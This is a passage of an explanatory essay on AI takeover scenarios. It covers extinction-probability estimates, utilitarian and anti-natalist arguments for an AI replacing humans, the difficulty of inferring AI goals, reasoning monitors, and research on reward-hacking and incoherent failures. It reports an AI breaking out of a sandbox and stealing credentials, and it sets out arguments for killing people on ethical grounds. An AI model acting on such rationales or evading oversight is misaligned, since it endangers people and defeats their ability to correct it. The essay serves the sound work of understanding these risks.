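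4. The chance that people have enough protection is then 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 per cent. It rises slightly because some AIs might not want rapid growth.

This leaves about a 25 per cent chance that industry kills a large fraction of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. Counting smaller disasters too, he expects industry to kill about 30 per cent of people on average.

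He adds a 4 per cent chance that an AI with an active motive to kill people, or to do something equivalent to them, causes extinction. Such a motive could come from training, where humans are a very prominent subject. Finally, if industry doesn't kill everyone, he expects the takeover itself to kill about 25 per cent of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction. If we treat the three causes as independent, the chance of extinction is

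1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 0.22

Greenblatt gives a rounded figure of 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. The expected share of people killed is therefore

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half of everyone alive.

We can see which input matters most by changing one at a time and keeping the rest of his figures in proportion. The second row uses a 12.5 per cent chance that an AI would care "even a little bit", because the reader who imagined the points system put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Each of the other rows doubles one danger.

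| Input changed | Greenblatt's figure | New figure | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 22% |
| AI has at least a small motive to spare people | 85% | 12.5% | 53% |
| That motive fails to protect them | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Takeover itself causes extinction | 5% | 10% | 27% |
| Active motive to kill causes extinction | 4% | 8% | 26% |

The first input has by far the largest effect, mainly because people disagree about it so much. The table may understate this effect. Greenblatt says that everyone would die if a fully powerful AI had no motive to spare them. Taking this literally would raise the figure in the second row above 80 per cent.

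The average number of deaths depends more on the takeover. If the takeover killed nobody, the expected share of people killed would fall from about a half to about a third. Greenblatt therefore thinks some precautions could save many lives even if AI eventually took control anyway, for example by limiting the harm from earlier, failed attempts.

Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. In the discussion of Soares's essay, he had earlier estimated a 50 per cent chance that an AI that took over would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a one-in-three chance that it would kill everyone. He later lowered both estimates after further thought, not because of any measurement, so his figures are most useful for showing where people disagree.

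### All or nothing?

John Clark Levin doubts that a takeover would kill about half of humanity, the average in Greenblatt's estimate. Greenblatt allows for outcomes on either side of that average, but Levin expects them to cluster much more at the extremes, with either very few deaths or nearly total extinction.

One of his reasons is that people who saw the oceans starting to boil would resist desperately, and would either stop the AI or give it a strong reason to exterminate them. He also thinks our defences would fail suddenly. In a pandemic, for example, hospitals keep deaths low until they run out of beds and medicine, and then deaths can rise more than tenfold. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few accidents kill a share in between.

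Levin gives a 29 per cent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions, an 8 per cent chance that a superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. Unlike Greenblatt's, these figures don't assume a takeover. If there is one, Levin expects about 89 per cent of people to die. We get the same number by treating the 63 per cent as futures without a takeover and assuming that the middle group loses half its people on average:

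(29 + 0.5 × 8) / (29 + 8) ≈ 0.89

So in almost all the mild outcomes in his forecast, AI never takes over. He is much more pessimistic than Greenblatt about what happens if it does.

His point about resistance is a good one for a takeover in stages, but it has less force once the AI holds effectively all power, as Greenblatt assumes, because people would then be no threat however angry they were. The comparison with airliners is weaker, since everyone on a plane crashes together, while people live all over the world in very different conditions. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population, which shows that a disaster can stop partway. But unlike a plague, an AI might look for survivors if it feared them.

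Levin also questions whether a rogue AI would calculate so carefully. Current models that defy people often seem to have slipped into a confused or malicious character. Such a system might kill everyone even if doing so caused it great harm, in which case it would hardly matter how little it would lose by sparing people.

### Survival without control

People could survive a takeover and still lose nearly everything else they hoped for. In Christiano's optimistic case, the AI keeps almost all the resources in the universe and gives people a trillionth. With the numbers used above, that would be 400 million stars, enough to make people extremely wealthy. But they would have no say over the rest, and they would keep their share only as long as the AI allowed it.

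Other kinds of survival are much worse. The AI might keep a few people in a shelter or a zoo. It might let everyone live out a normal life but prevent them from having children, so that humanity died out without anyone being killed. An AI that cared about people in a distorted way might keep them alive in conditions worse than death. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay complained that people who are reassured by the idea of an AI caring slightly about humans seldom mention this possibility.

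How much it matters whether an AI kills people or only disempowers them depends on what one values. Soares cares mostly about the long-term future of the universe, so he has spent little time on whether people would end up dead or in an alien zoo. A critic answered that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He argued that it is misleading to tell them extinction is nearly certain if it isn't. Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about the death toll shouldn't change what most people do about AI, because a takeover would be terrible either way.

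That seems right for decisions about whether to risk a takeover. A 25 per cent chance of extinction is intolerable, and so is a 50 per cent chance of being killed. The difference matters more for people who would have to live under such an AI. Their safety would depend on a concern that was weak to begin with, in a system whose values might keep changing, and they would have no way to correct it.

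## Could an AI harm people on ethical grounds?

An AI that cared deeply about others could still be dangerous, because it might follow a moral principle to a conclusion that almost everyone rejects. Human ethics already contains such principles. Total utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of wellbeing, counting suffering as negative. Critics object that this would permit killing everyone alive, so long as equally happy or happier beings took their place. Knutsson (2017) quotes the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who wrote in 1984 that this "replacement argument" was one reason many philosophers had rejected the theory.

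### Eight hundred billion minds

Feeding eight billion people takes about 0.8 terawatts, or 100 watts each. Suppose that a conscious digital mind could run on 1 watt. The same energy would then support

0.8 × 10¹² W ÷ 1 W = 800 billion minds

or a hundred for every person. Nobody knows whether a conscious mind could run on so little. The human brain uses about 20 watts, and at that rate there would be only five digital minds for each person. On the other hand, people use about 20 terawatts once we include heating, transport and industry, and that would run 2,500 of the 1-watt minds for each person.

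This sum gives an AI a reason to replace people only if it accepts several further premises:

1. The digital minds would be conscious, and their lives would be about as good as ours or better.
2. Wellbeing can be added up across individuals, and it doesn't matter whose it is.
3. Creating a happy new being is as good as keeping an existing one alive and equally happy.
4. People and digital minds compete for the same energy.
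5. The right act is whatever produces the greatest total, even if it involves killing.

Total utilitarianism supplies premises 2, 3 and 5, while premises 1 and 4 are factual claims. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) give many reasons to expect that something like premise 1 could come true. They call a being that is far better than any human at turning resources into wellbeing a "super-beneficiary". A digital mind might think thousands of times faster than we do and so fit many years of experience into one. Its designers could leave out boredom, which wears down our pleasures, and make its pleasures more intense. Evolution may have given us stronger pains than pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, designers could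 create minds that want something very easy to provide, such as the existence of at least fourteen stars.

An AI that doubted premise 1 might still replace us. Let p be the probability that the new minds would be conscious. For each person replaced, the expected gain is 100p lives and the loss is one. An AI that simply maximised expected wellbeing would therefore replace us whenever p was above 1 per cent, even if it thought there was a 98 per cent chance that the new minds felt nothing.

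Total utilitarianism sets no limit on how much happiness is enough, which supports premise 4 even for an AI with plenty of energy. Feeding everyone would take very little of that energy, but however many digital minds the AI was already running, it could add another 800 billion by using our share too. In this respect, the AI resembles the paperclip maximiser, except that it makes happy minds instead of paperclips.

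Knutsson suggests that an AI with roughly these values might kill people for the same reasons as an indifferent one, to use their resources or to stop them interfering. But he thinks a utilitarian would plausibly favour a careful, peaceful approach to building advanced AI, because a failed attempt at replacement could lose a vast amount of future happiness or even create vast suffering. This argument weakens as failure becomes less likely.

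### Rights, uncertainty and consent

An AI that recognised a right not to be killed would reject premise 5, and the number of digital minds would no longer affect whether it thought killing was permissible. Some utilitarians say they can offer nearly the same protection, because people's calculations go wrong so often that they do the most good by following firm rules against killing. Knutsson replies that utilitarianism would still count the killing as right if it really produced the best result. And if it is ever worth setting a rule aside to calculate, it is surely worth doing so when the fate of everyone on Earth is at stake.

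A contributor to the online discussion *How do most utilitarians feel about replacement* calls total replacement monomaniacal and overconfident, and says that convinced consequentialists would have wanted to commit in advance not to do it. Such a commitment makes sense for agents who need one another's trust. The discussion also considers an agent who can already dominate everyone else on Earth. That agent would gain much less from keeping the commitment, so the commitment would have to be part of its values and not just a strategy.

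On other views, premise 3 is false. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". If we have no duty to create new beings, then nobody has a reason to harm existing people in order to create the 800 billion possible minds. But a strict version of this view also implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for future generations, so most people reject it. A weaker version gives extra weight to people who already exist. In the example, each existing person would have to count more than a hundred times as much as a possible mind for this to save them. The protection also ends once the digital minds have been created, because they then exist too.

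An AI might be unsure which moral theory is right. Shulman and Bostrom point out that its actions would then depend on how it handles that uncertainty. It might devote everything to super-beneficiaries because the possible gain was so large, even if it thought this was probably not the best use of resources. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible that it should set aside some resources for existing humans, even if it thought those resources would probably do more good elsewhere.

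Their suggested compromise gives 99.99 per cent of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. A total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99 per cent as good as the ideal. They think that ordinary people might consider it more than 90 per cent as good as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. Whether it is a good deal for people depends heavily on how much there is to share:

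| Energy available | Human share (0.01%) | What it would provide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 TW, as in the example | 80 megawatts | Food energy for 800,000 people |
| All the sunlight that the Earth absorbs | 12 TW | About 60 per cent of what humanity uses now |
| The Sun's entire output | 38 billion TW | Nearly two billion times what humanity uses now |

So the same percentage could mean either mass starvation or enormous wealth. An AI that wanted to honour the compromise would have to keep people alive through the early stages, when they would need a share much larger than 0.01 per cent.

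Requiring consent would also block the killing. Knutsson quotes the utilitarian philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who hopes that humans will one day step down in favour of wiser and happier beings, including artificial ones. Tännsjö may have in mind a gradual, peaceful change that people could accept or refuse. Christiano expects ordinary helpers to respect a refusal, but in the discussion below Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), he grants that some utilitarians might, at least without reflection, "help" people in a way that most would regard as no better than murder. A consent requirement protects people strongly only if the AI has to accept a refusal and may not keep pressing them until they agree.

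### An equal share of too little

People could lose nearly everything without anyone violating their rights. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which many people propose as a remedy for unemployment caused by AI. If governments had $80 trillion a year to pay out, eight billion people would get $10,000 each. If 800 billion digital minds had an equal claim, each person and each digital mind would get $99. A person could not live on that, but a digital mind that ran on 1 watt easily could, because it would need only about 9 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. Dividing the money by need might be even worse for people, because the sum that kept one person alive for a day could keep a digital mind running for a year. If every person and digital mind had one vote, humans would make up less than 1 per cent of the electorate and could not count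 on changing the rules.

This result rests on three popular principles: equal treatment, democracy and the freedom to reproduce. They work for humans partly because we take a long time to produce children. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. We would limit how often anyone did this, perhaps by requiring parents to set aside enough money before making each child. If people could copy themselves, we might make each person share a single vote with their copies. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that similar limits on digital minds may be acceptable, because we would apply them to ourselves in the same situation.

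They are much more wary of giving humans priority simply because they are human. They ask whether this would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy, and they propose that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They also discuss designing digital minds that would want to protect people's property and privileges. This sounds like breeding contented servants, but they note that a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's to chance.

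*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* criticises Shulman and Bostrom for conflating two ways human interests could be outweighed. A super-beneficiary is an individual who gets more out of resources than any human, but their first reason for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds would be numerous. The distinction matters for an AI's ethics because some moral views compare people's claims one at a time, without adding them up. An AI with such a view would not let a billion small claims override one person's claim to life, but it might still favour a single digital mind whose claim was stronger than that person's.

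### Metzinger's benevolent superintelligence

Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines an AI that reaches a grim conclusion out of concern about suffering. Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence is bad, or at least that being born as a human is. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence is benevolent, respects our values and reasons about ethics better than we do.
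2. It discovers that conscious creatures on Earth suffer much more than they realise, and that their lives almost never reach a neutral balance.
3. It also discovers that suffering is more urgent than happiness, and that our own values already imply that reducing it comes first.
4. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
5. So it would be best for all future self-conscious beings on this planet not to exist.

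Humans cannot see this, in Metzinger's story, because evolution has given them an "existence bias" that makes them do almost anything to stay alive.

Premises 2 and 3 support each other. Suppose that a life contains 90 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, and that the AI gives suffering k times as much weight. The value of the life is then

90 − 40k

which is negative if k is greater than 2.25. An AI could therefore accept that most people are happy most of the time and still judge their lives to be bad overall. If it gave absolute priority to reducing suffering, the 90 units could never make up for the 40.

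Metzinger acknowledges that premise 2 might be false, and there is little agreement about how to measure whether lives are good or bad. Knutsson cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. One gave chickens raised for meat a 3, and the other gave them a −8. If experts can't agree whether these chickens' lives are good or bad, a claim about all sentient creatures needs far better evidence than anyone now has. A superintelligence might find that evidence, but the thought experiment depends on the assumption that it would support premise 2.

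Premise 4 is a better argument against creating someone than for killing someone. A person who dies young loses decades that she wanted, even though she is not around to miss them. Metzinger says that anti-natalists generally don't want to kill anyone and would rather persuade people to stop having children. The danger comes from the existence bias. People normally defend themselves against a bad moral argument by rejecting it, but an AI that believed people had this bias would expect them to reject even a good argument. Metzinger predicts that humans would immediately declare war on such a system. It might then have to choose between giving up its aim and using force.

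Killing everyone could also fail to reduce suffering. Knutsson notes that if only humans died, there would be more room for wild animals, many of which die young from hunger, disease or injury. If all life on Earth died, creatures that suffer might evolve again. An AI that considered this might keep people alive to help reduce suffering, or it might sterilise the planet to make sure nothing lived there again.

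Metzinger describes a kinder alternative in which the AI changes our brains so that our lives become worth living, though he adds that wild animals would probably keep suffering. He assigns no probability to either outcome and insists that the story is not a prediction. Human philosophers who want to minimise suffering have tried to avoid the conclusion that all sentient life should end. In *Exit Duty Generator*, for example, Häyry (2023) revises negative utilitarianism in response to the traditional objection that it would require this. He can treat that conclusion as a sign that something in the theory is wrong, but an AI might accept it.

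### When humans become a small part of morality

Many people admire the idea that moral concern should extend to more and more kinds of beings. An AI that took this idea further than we do could give human interests their full weight, and those interests could still hardly affect its decisions.

An AI might extend its moral concern to simpler creatures. The soil contains about 4 × 10²⁰ nematode worms, or 50 billion for each person. If the AI valued each nematode a billionth as much as a human, it would value all of them together about 50 times as much as humanity. It could then decide to flood a city for the nematodes' benefit without thinking badly of people.

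An AI might also extend its concern to beings greater than us. People often justify putting humans before animals by pointing to our intelligence, our art or the richness of our experience. All of these come in degrees, so there could be beings that exceed us as far as we exceed squirrels. Engineers planning a dam rarely count the losses of the squirrels in the valley, even though they don't hate them. An AI that had learned this way of ranking creatures from human writing could apply it to humans. The greater beings wouldn't have to exist yet, because the AI might think it wrong to delay creating them.

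One answer is that everyone above a certain threshold has equal moral status. This fits the way we treat other people, since a brilliant physicist has no greater right to life than anyone else. But an AI that accepted the threshold and wanted to maximise value might still fill the world with minds that only just passed it. It would also have to decide how to count a digital mind that could split into a thousand copies and later merge them.

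Shulman and Bostrom make a related point about the size of minds. If wellbeing grows more slowly than the resources needed to build a larger mind, the most efficient way to produce it is to make enormous numbers of tiny minds. If it grows faster, a few giant minds are best. It would be a strange coincidence if minds of our size were the most efficient, so an AI that looked only for the most efficient way to produce wellbeing would be unlikely to choose humans.

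Ordinary tests might not reveal such an ethics. An AI that held it could agree with us that kicking a puppy is worse than killing a mosquito, and that saving a child matters more than either. The questionnaires that researchers have given to current models might also fail to reveal it, because they mostly ask which of two outcomes the model prefers. A utilitarian and someone who thinks that killing is always wrong may prefer the same outcome but disagree about what one may do to bring it about.

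Current models don't seem to follow any single principle very consistently. They sometimes rank outcomes one way in a school essay and another way in a news article, which a committed utilitarian would not do. This inconsistency makes today's models less likely to follow one moral theory to its conclusions, but it also makes it hard to say which principles a more consistent successor would keep.

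### Would a worthy successor make up for our extinction?

Some prominent people in AI are less troubled by the idea of AI replacing humans. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sutton asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed us all, and called it "kind of arrogant" to think that our form of life should last for ever. They also cite a New York Times report that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

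*The standard case for delaying AI* gives a more careful argument for a similar view. Most disasters that could end humanity would also end civilisation. But AI systems that killed or disempowered us could go on to build a civilisation across the galaxies, so the future might keep some of its moral value. Someone who cares only about the total amount of value therefore can't treat extinction by AI as equivalent to extinction by an asteroid.

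Soares agrees that a future full of strange minds could be wonderful, but denies that AI would produce one by default. In a parable from *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, one engineer is reassured that an AI's values will at least be complex. The AI then burns everyone for fuel, along with any young alien civilisations it meets. It fills the galaxies with puppet shows in which no two puppets ever speak the same words. The shows are complex, but no conscious being watches them, and the AI itself has never felt anything.

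Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence may not be conscious, and that even a conscious one probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with other happy minds. Respect for different ways of life is itself a value, and most possible minds wouldn't have it. *Cosmopolitan value* therefore describes the disagreement as factual. An imagined speaker in it tells the other side that they would be just as horrified if they really understood what a paperclip maximiser would do with the universe.

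Christiano thinks this misses the point of Hanson and Sutton's position. As he summarises it, humans and AIs will probably want different things, and people would prefer to get their own way. But people shouldn't make enormous sacrifices for that, or keep AIs as slaves for ever, since they wouldn't want such treatment if the roles were reversed. Our ancestors also left the world to descendants whose values they would sometimes have disliked. On this view, stories about paperclips or puppets persuade us only because their premise is that whatever the AI creates will be sterile.

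That criticism is fair, because the parable doesn't show that such an outcome is likely. The present evidence doesn't strongly support either side. Models that learn from human writing may inherit more of what we value than Soares expects, but nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI is conscious, so nobody can yet tell a worthy successor from one that isn't conscious. Until they can, even someone who would gladly give up the world to happier minds has a strong reason to wait.

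A worthy successor wouldn't usually need to kill us, either. Shulman and Bostrom reckon that it could have 99.99 per cent of everything and still leave people very well off. If it killed eight billion people to get the remaining 0.01 per cent, most of us would take that as proof that it wasn't worthy. Only someone who already accepted total utilitarian premises could count the killing in the AI's favour. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves want humanity to build superintelligence one day, and they would consider it dystopian to lock in twenty-first-century values for ever.

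### Moral error or moral discovery?

Suppose an AI far better at reasoning than any human announced one of these conclusions. Most people would reject it, but most people have been wrong about morality before. If our ancestors had built an AI that could never reach a conclusion they found outrageous, it might have defended slavery forever. But we would have no protection against an AI's mistakes if we always had to accept its conclusions.

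Gloor argues in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* that the answer depends on what the AI's makers meant by ethics. If they told it to work out people's values from their choices, it would never conclude that people suffer from an existence bias, because people nearly always choose to stay alive. If they instead told it to work out what people would want with better information and more consistent values, it could reach Metzinger's conclusion. But there are many ways to make a person's values consistent, and the makers would have had to choose one. If the AI reached a conclusion that nearly everyone rejected, people would have to decide whether they trusted their instructions to it more than their own reaction.

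This difficulty is most serious if there are no moral facts apart from what people value. Metzinger thinks there are none, and says his superintelligence only tries to find out what is in our best interest. Without such facts, an "error" is a conclusion we would not endorse after the right kind of reflection, and people may disagree about which kind is right. If there are moral facts, an AI could in principle discover one that was terrible for us, but we would still need some way to tell that it had.

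Gloor suggests that we might accept a surprising conclusion if the AI could convince us by argument, without trickery. This test is reasonable for a human adviser, but a superintelligence might be able to convince us of almost anything, and we might not recognise the trick. The AI's own sense that it had reasoned carefully would not show that its conclusion was right either. A participant in the discussion of Soares's essay observes that many people have come to believe in maximising pleasure through reflection, a process that horrifies him but didn't horrify them.

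People could check an AI's moral conclusion in some ways without having to out-argue it. They could separate its factual claims from its moral ones and test the facts independently, such as Metzinger's claim about how much creatures suffer. They could also build several systems with different training data and different accounts of ethics, and see whether all of them reached the same conclusion. Agreement would be some evidence of a moral discovery, but weaker evidence if the systems had all learned from the same human books, which contain many utilitarian arguments.

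People could also insist on a long wait before anyone acts on such a conclusion, if the result would be irreversible. If it is right to replace humanity, it will probably still be right in a hundred years. Using the earlier round figure of ten billion years for the loss of reachable resources, a total utilitarian would count a century's delay as losing about one part in 100 million of the future. An AI that was even slightly unsure of its reasoning should be willing to accept that loss. Metzinger's superintelligence would find waiting much harder to accept, because every year of delay would add to the suffering it wanted to prevent. It would wait only if it also cared about something else, such as people's right to refuse.

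## Why are the outcomes hard to predict?

A powerful AI with alien values might use up what people need to live, keep a few of them in comfort, or replace them with minds it considered happier. It is hard to predict which, for four reasons. Nobody can foresee the methods of a much better planner, or infer a system's goals from its behaviour alone. The meaning of those goals may also change as the system learns more, and nobody has a theory for predicting what a training run will produce.

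### A better player's moves

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who could predict its every move could have played as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers weren't that good at chess, so they couldn't have known its moves in advance, but they knew it would try to win. In *Vingean uncertainty*, Yudkowsky uses this example to describe how we reason about something smarter than we are. We become more confident of the outcome even as we become less sure of its actions. He names the idea after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor rejected the story, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

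Suppose the chess program Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer gives each a 5 per cent chance. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the observer's percentages. The observer has the same expectations about either program's next move, but should bet on Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes an odd-looking move, it has probably found something good that the observer missed, while the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

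Russell applies this to extinction in an interview in Prothom Alo. If you asked chimpanzees how humans could wipe them out, he says, they probably couldn't give all the right answers. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought AI companies were acting irresponsibly, wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). If Yudkowsky is right, we should expect this difficulty, so it is only weak evidence against the danger. But it isn't evidence for the danger either, since someone with a baseless fear would also struggle to give specifics.

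Intelligence has limits too. In noughts and crosses, people already know the best play, so a superintelligence could not find a better move. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict. The research group AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks, where each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about five. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown about 240 million times, to the size of a disk. A superintelligence could not plan a long series of such bounces in advance, though it might be able to nudge the ball along the way.

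### Two goals, one set of actions

If we knew what an AI wanted, we could at least say where it was heading. The obvious way to find out is to watch what it does, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this can't work without further assumptions. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all its mistakes and biases. Together they produce the agent's policy π, a rule for what it does in each situation:

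p(R) = π

An observer sees only π. For any reward function at all, some planner would produce exactly the same actions.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a medical AI always prescribes the cheaper of two drugs, although the expensive one works better. At least four explanations fit:

| Goal | How the AI chooses | Drug it prescribes now | Drug it would prescribe if it planned perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
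| Patients recover | Overrates the cheap drug | Cheap | Expensive |
| Spending stays low | Plans well | Cheap | Cheap |
| Patients stay ill | Overrates the cheap drug and picks whatever seems worst for its own goal | Cheap | Cheap |
| None | Prescribes the cheap drug out of habit | Cheap | Either |

The AI's record is the same in every row. The differences appear only when its planning improves, which developers are trying to achieve.

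The third row looks absurd, but it illustrates a general result. Let −R be the opposite of the goal R, and let −p be a planner that treats every goal as its opposite. The two reversals cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

The third explanation is about as simple as the first when measured by the length of a computer program, because reversing a sign twice adds very little code. Such explanations therefore can't be rejected as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanations are useless ones, such as that an agent wants nothing or wants to do exactly what it does. A realistic account of a person is much longer, because it would have to include details such as how much the last digits of someone's social security number affect what they will pay for goods, and why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

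People still manage to work out what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what people usually want and how they usually go wrong, which we didn't get from observation alone. Those assumptions may fail for an AI unlike us. An AI that tried to learn human values by watching people would also need similar assumptions to tell our wishes from our mistakes.

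In practice, besides observing a system's behaviour, researchers know how they trained it and can study its internal activity. They can also reasonably assume that a superintelligence plans well, which rules out the first and third rows of the table. But that still leaves an AI that wants low spending and one that just likes prescribing this particular drug. Those two would behave differently as soon as someone invented an even cheaper drug.

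### When the picture of the world changes

Even a goal that we knew exactly could become unclear to the AI that has it. An AI's ontology is the set of things in its model of the world, and its goal may refer to some of them. If the AI replaces that model with a better one, the new model may not contain those things. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. In the paper's example, an AI that has learned classical physics must keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental or even clearly defined objects, so it has to work out what its goal now means.

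de Blanc tested a possible solution on a tiny world. An AI believes that it is in a corridor with four squares, and it wants to stand at the right-hand end. Then it discovers that there are five squares. de Blanc's program looks for the translation between the two models that lets each predict the other's movements and sensor readings as well as possible. It then gives each new square s the value

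U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t)

where φ(t | s) is the probability that new square s corresponds to old square t. In the best of ten runs, the two ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one. The middle square matched each of the two old inner squares with a probability of about a half. The AI therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

The AI would have had more trouble if it had wanted to stand in the second square from the left. The new middle square would then count as about half a success, and the original goal doesn't determine whether it should. A goal about human survival could have the same problem. Suppose an AI wants to keep people alive and then learns how to run scanned brains as software. If it decides that a scan counts as the living person, it might see no loss in using the land that people's bodies depend on.

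These crises need not end badly. Physicists carried the concept of temperature over to quantum theory without much difficulty, and people who learn that a table is mostly empty space still want tables. De Blanc suggests studying how humans reinterpret their values in such cases. He describes his own method as ad hoc, and it works only for small, simple models. Developers could avoid the problem by defining an AI's goal entirely in terms of its sensor readings, which don't change when its theories do. But he finds this unsatisfactory because the AI might then tamper with the readings instead of changing the world.

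### Training runs as experiments

Developers can't calculate in advance what training will produce. Pachocki doesn't expect a satisfactory theory of generalisation soon. He describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company, and says the results become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. Present methods also tend to improve skills that are easy to measure faster than skills that are hard to measure. An AI could therefore be better than people at enough things to be dangerous while still failing at others, and we couldn't tell from any single test score how close it was to that point.

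Without a theory, developers have to check each model after training it. Pachocki thinks this ability is arguably more important at present than the alignment techniques themselves. OpenAI's main method, reading the model's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable. The company hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users when it released the model, mainly to avoid later pressure to train the reasoning to look good. But even honest reasoning reveals only the intentions that a model needs to write down to act on them. Pachocki hopes to supplement this method with monitors that have direct access to a network's internal activity. He also says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, so progress is possible without a theory, though he doubts that alignment will necessarily keep up with capability.

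### Would a failing AI be a hot mess?

An AI could be hard to predict and still pursue some goal steadily. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from a research fellowship at Anthropic, tested a rival possibility, that capable models mostly fail by acting inconsistently. They gave each model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its errors into two parts:

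Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence":

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, as an AI steadily pursuing the wrong goal might. A score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

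In the coding experiments, the researchers recorded which tests the model's code passed. If the code passes a particular test in a share s of attempts, the error is 1 − s, the squared bias is (1 − s)² and the variance is s(1 − s), so the error-incoherence for that test is s. For example, a model that passes 4 times out of 10 has an error of 0.6, with 0.36 from bias and 0.24 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.4. A model that never passes has an error-incoherence of 0, whether it is sabotaging the code or just can't write it.

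Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Their clearest finding was that models made less consistent errors on tasks where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks might simply be more confusing, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same task. Errors were substantially less consistent in the longer attempts, although these were about as accurate as the shorter ones. When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response nearly every time.

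Making models larger had mixed effects. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models (up to 32 billion parameters) were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Averaging several answers reduces variance, but an AI acting in the world often can't undo its actions and try again.

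Hägele and colleagues suggest from these results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. An accident like that could kill many people, but an AI that behaved this way would probably struggle to carry out a plan to take over the world and then use up its resources.

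In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critic who writes as RobertM argued that the paper conflates a narrow technical measure with the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". By that measure, a broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent, while a superb model could count as very incoherent if its few remaining errors were random. In replies to the post, the researchers accepted that the word had confused readers and that some of their writing had overstated the results' implications for superintelligence. They still thought that random errors would be safer, because any unintended goal would probably differ from one run to the next.

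*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about longer reasoning. A long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one can, so the inconsistency might come from the questions rather than the models. This explanation is reasonable, but the models' errors would be just as inconsistent if it were true.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a more important limit, which is that training in their tests had rewarded roughly what people wanted. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may pursue it more consistently, and bias would come to dominate. Financial Express describes an Anthropic experiment with a model that could exploit flaws in its reward system during training. In a later test, the model persisted in trying to complete its task, breaking out of a simulated sandbox, stealing credentials and attacking infrastructure.

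The models that Hägele and colleagues tested also date from mid-2025, and companies are working to build systems that can complete long projects. The researchers answer that this work reduces the total number of errors but doesn't specifically target the random ones. Their finding is fairly good evidence that these models' mistakes did not mostly come from a hidden, steady goal. It is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which by definition would make far fewer mistakes of any kind.

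### Can an unpredictable outcome be confidently fatal?

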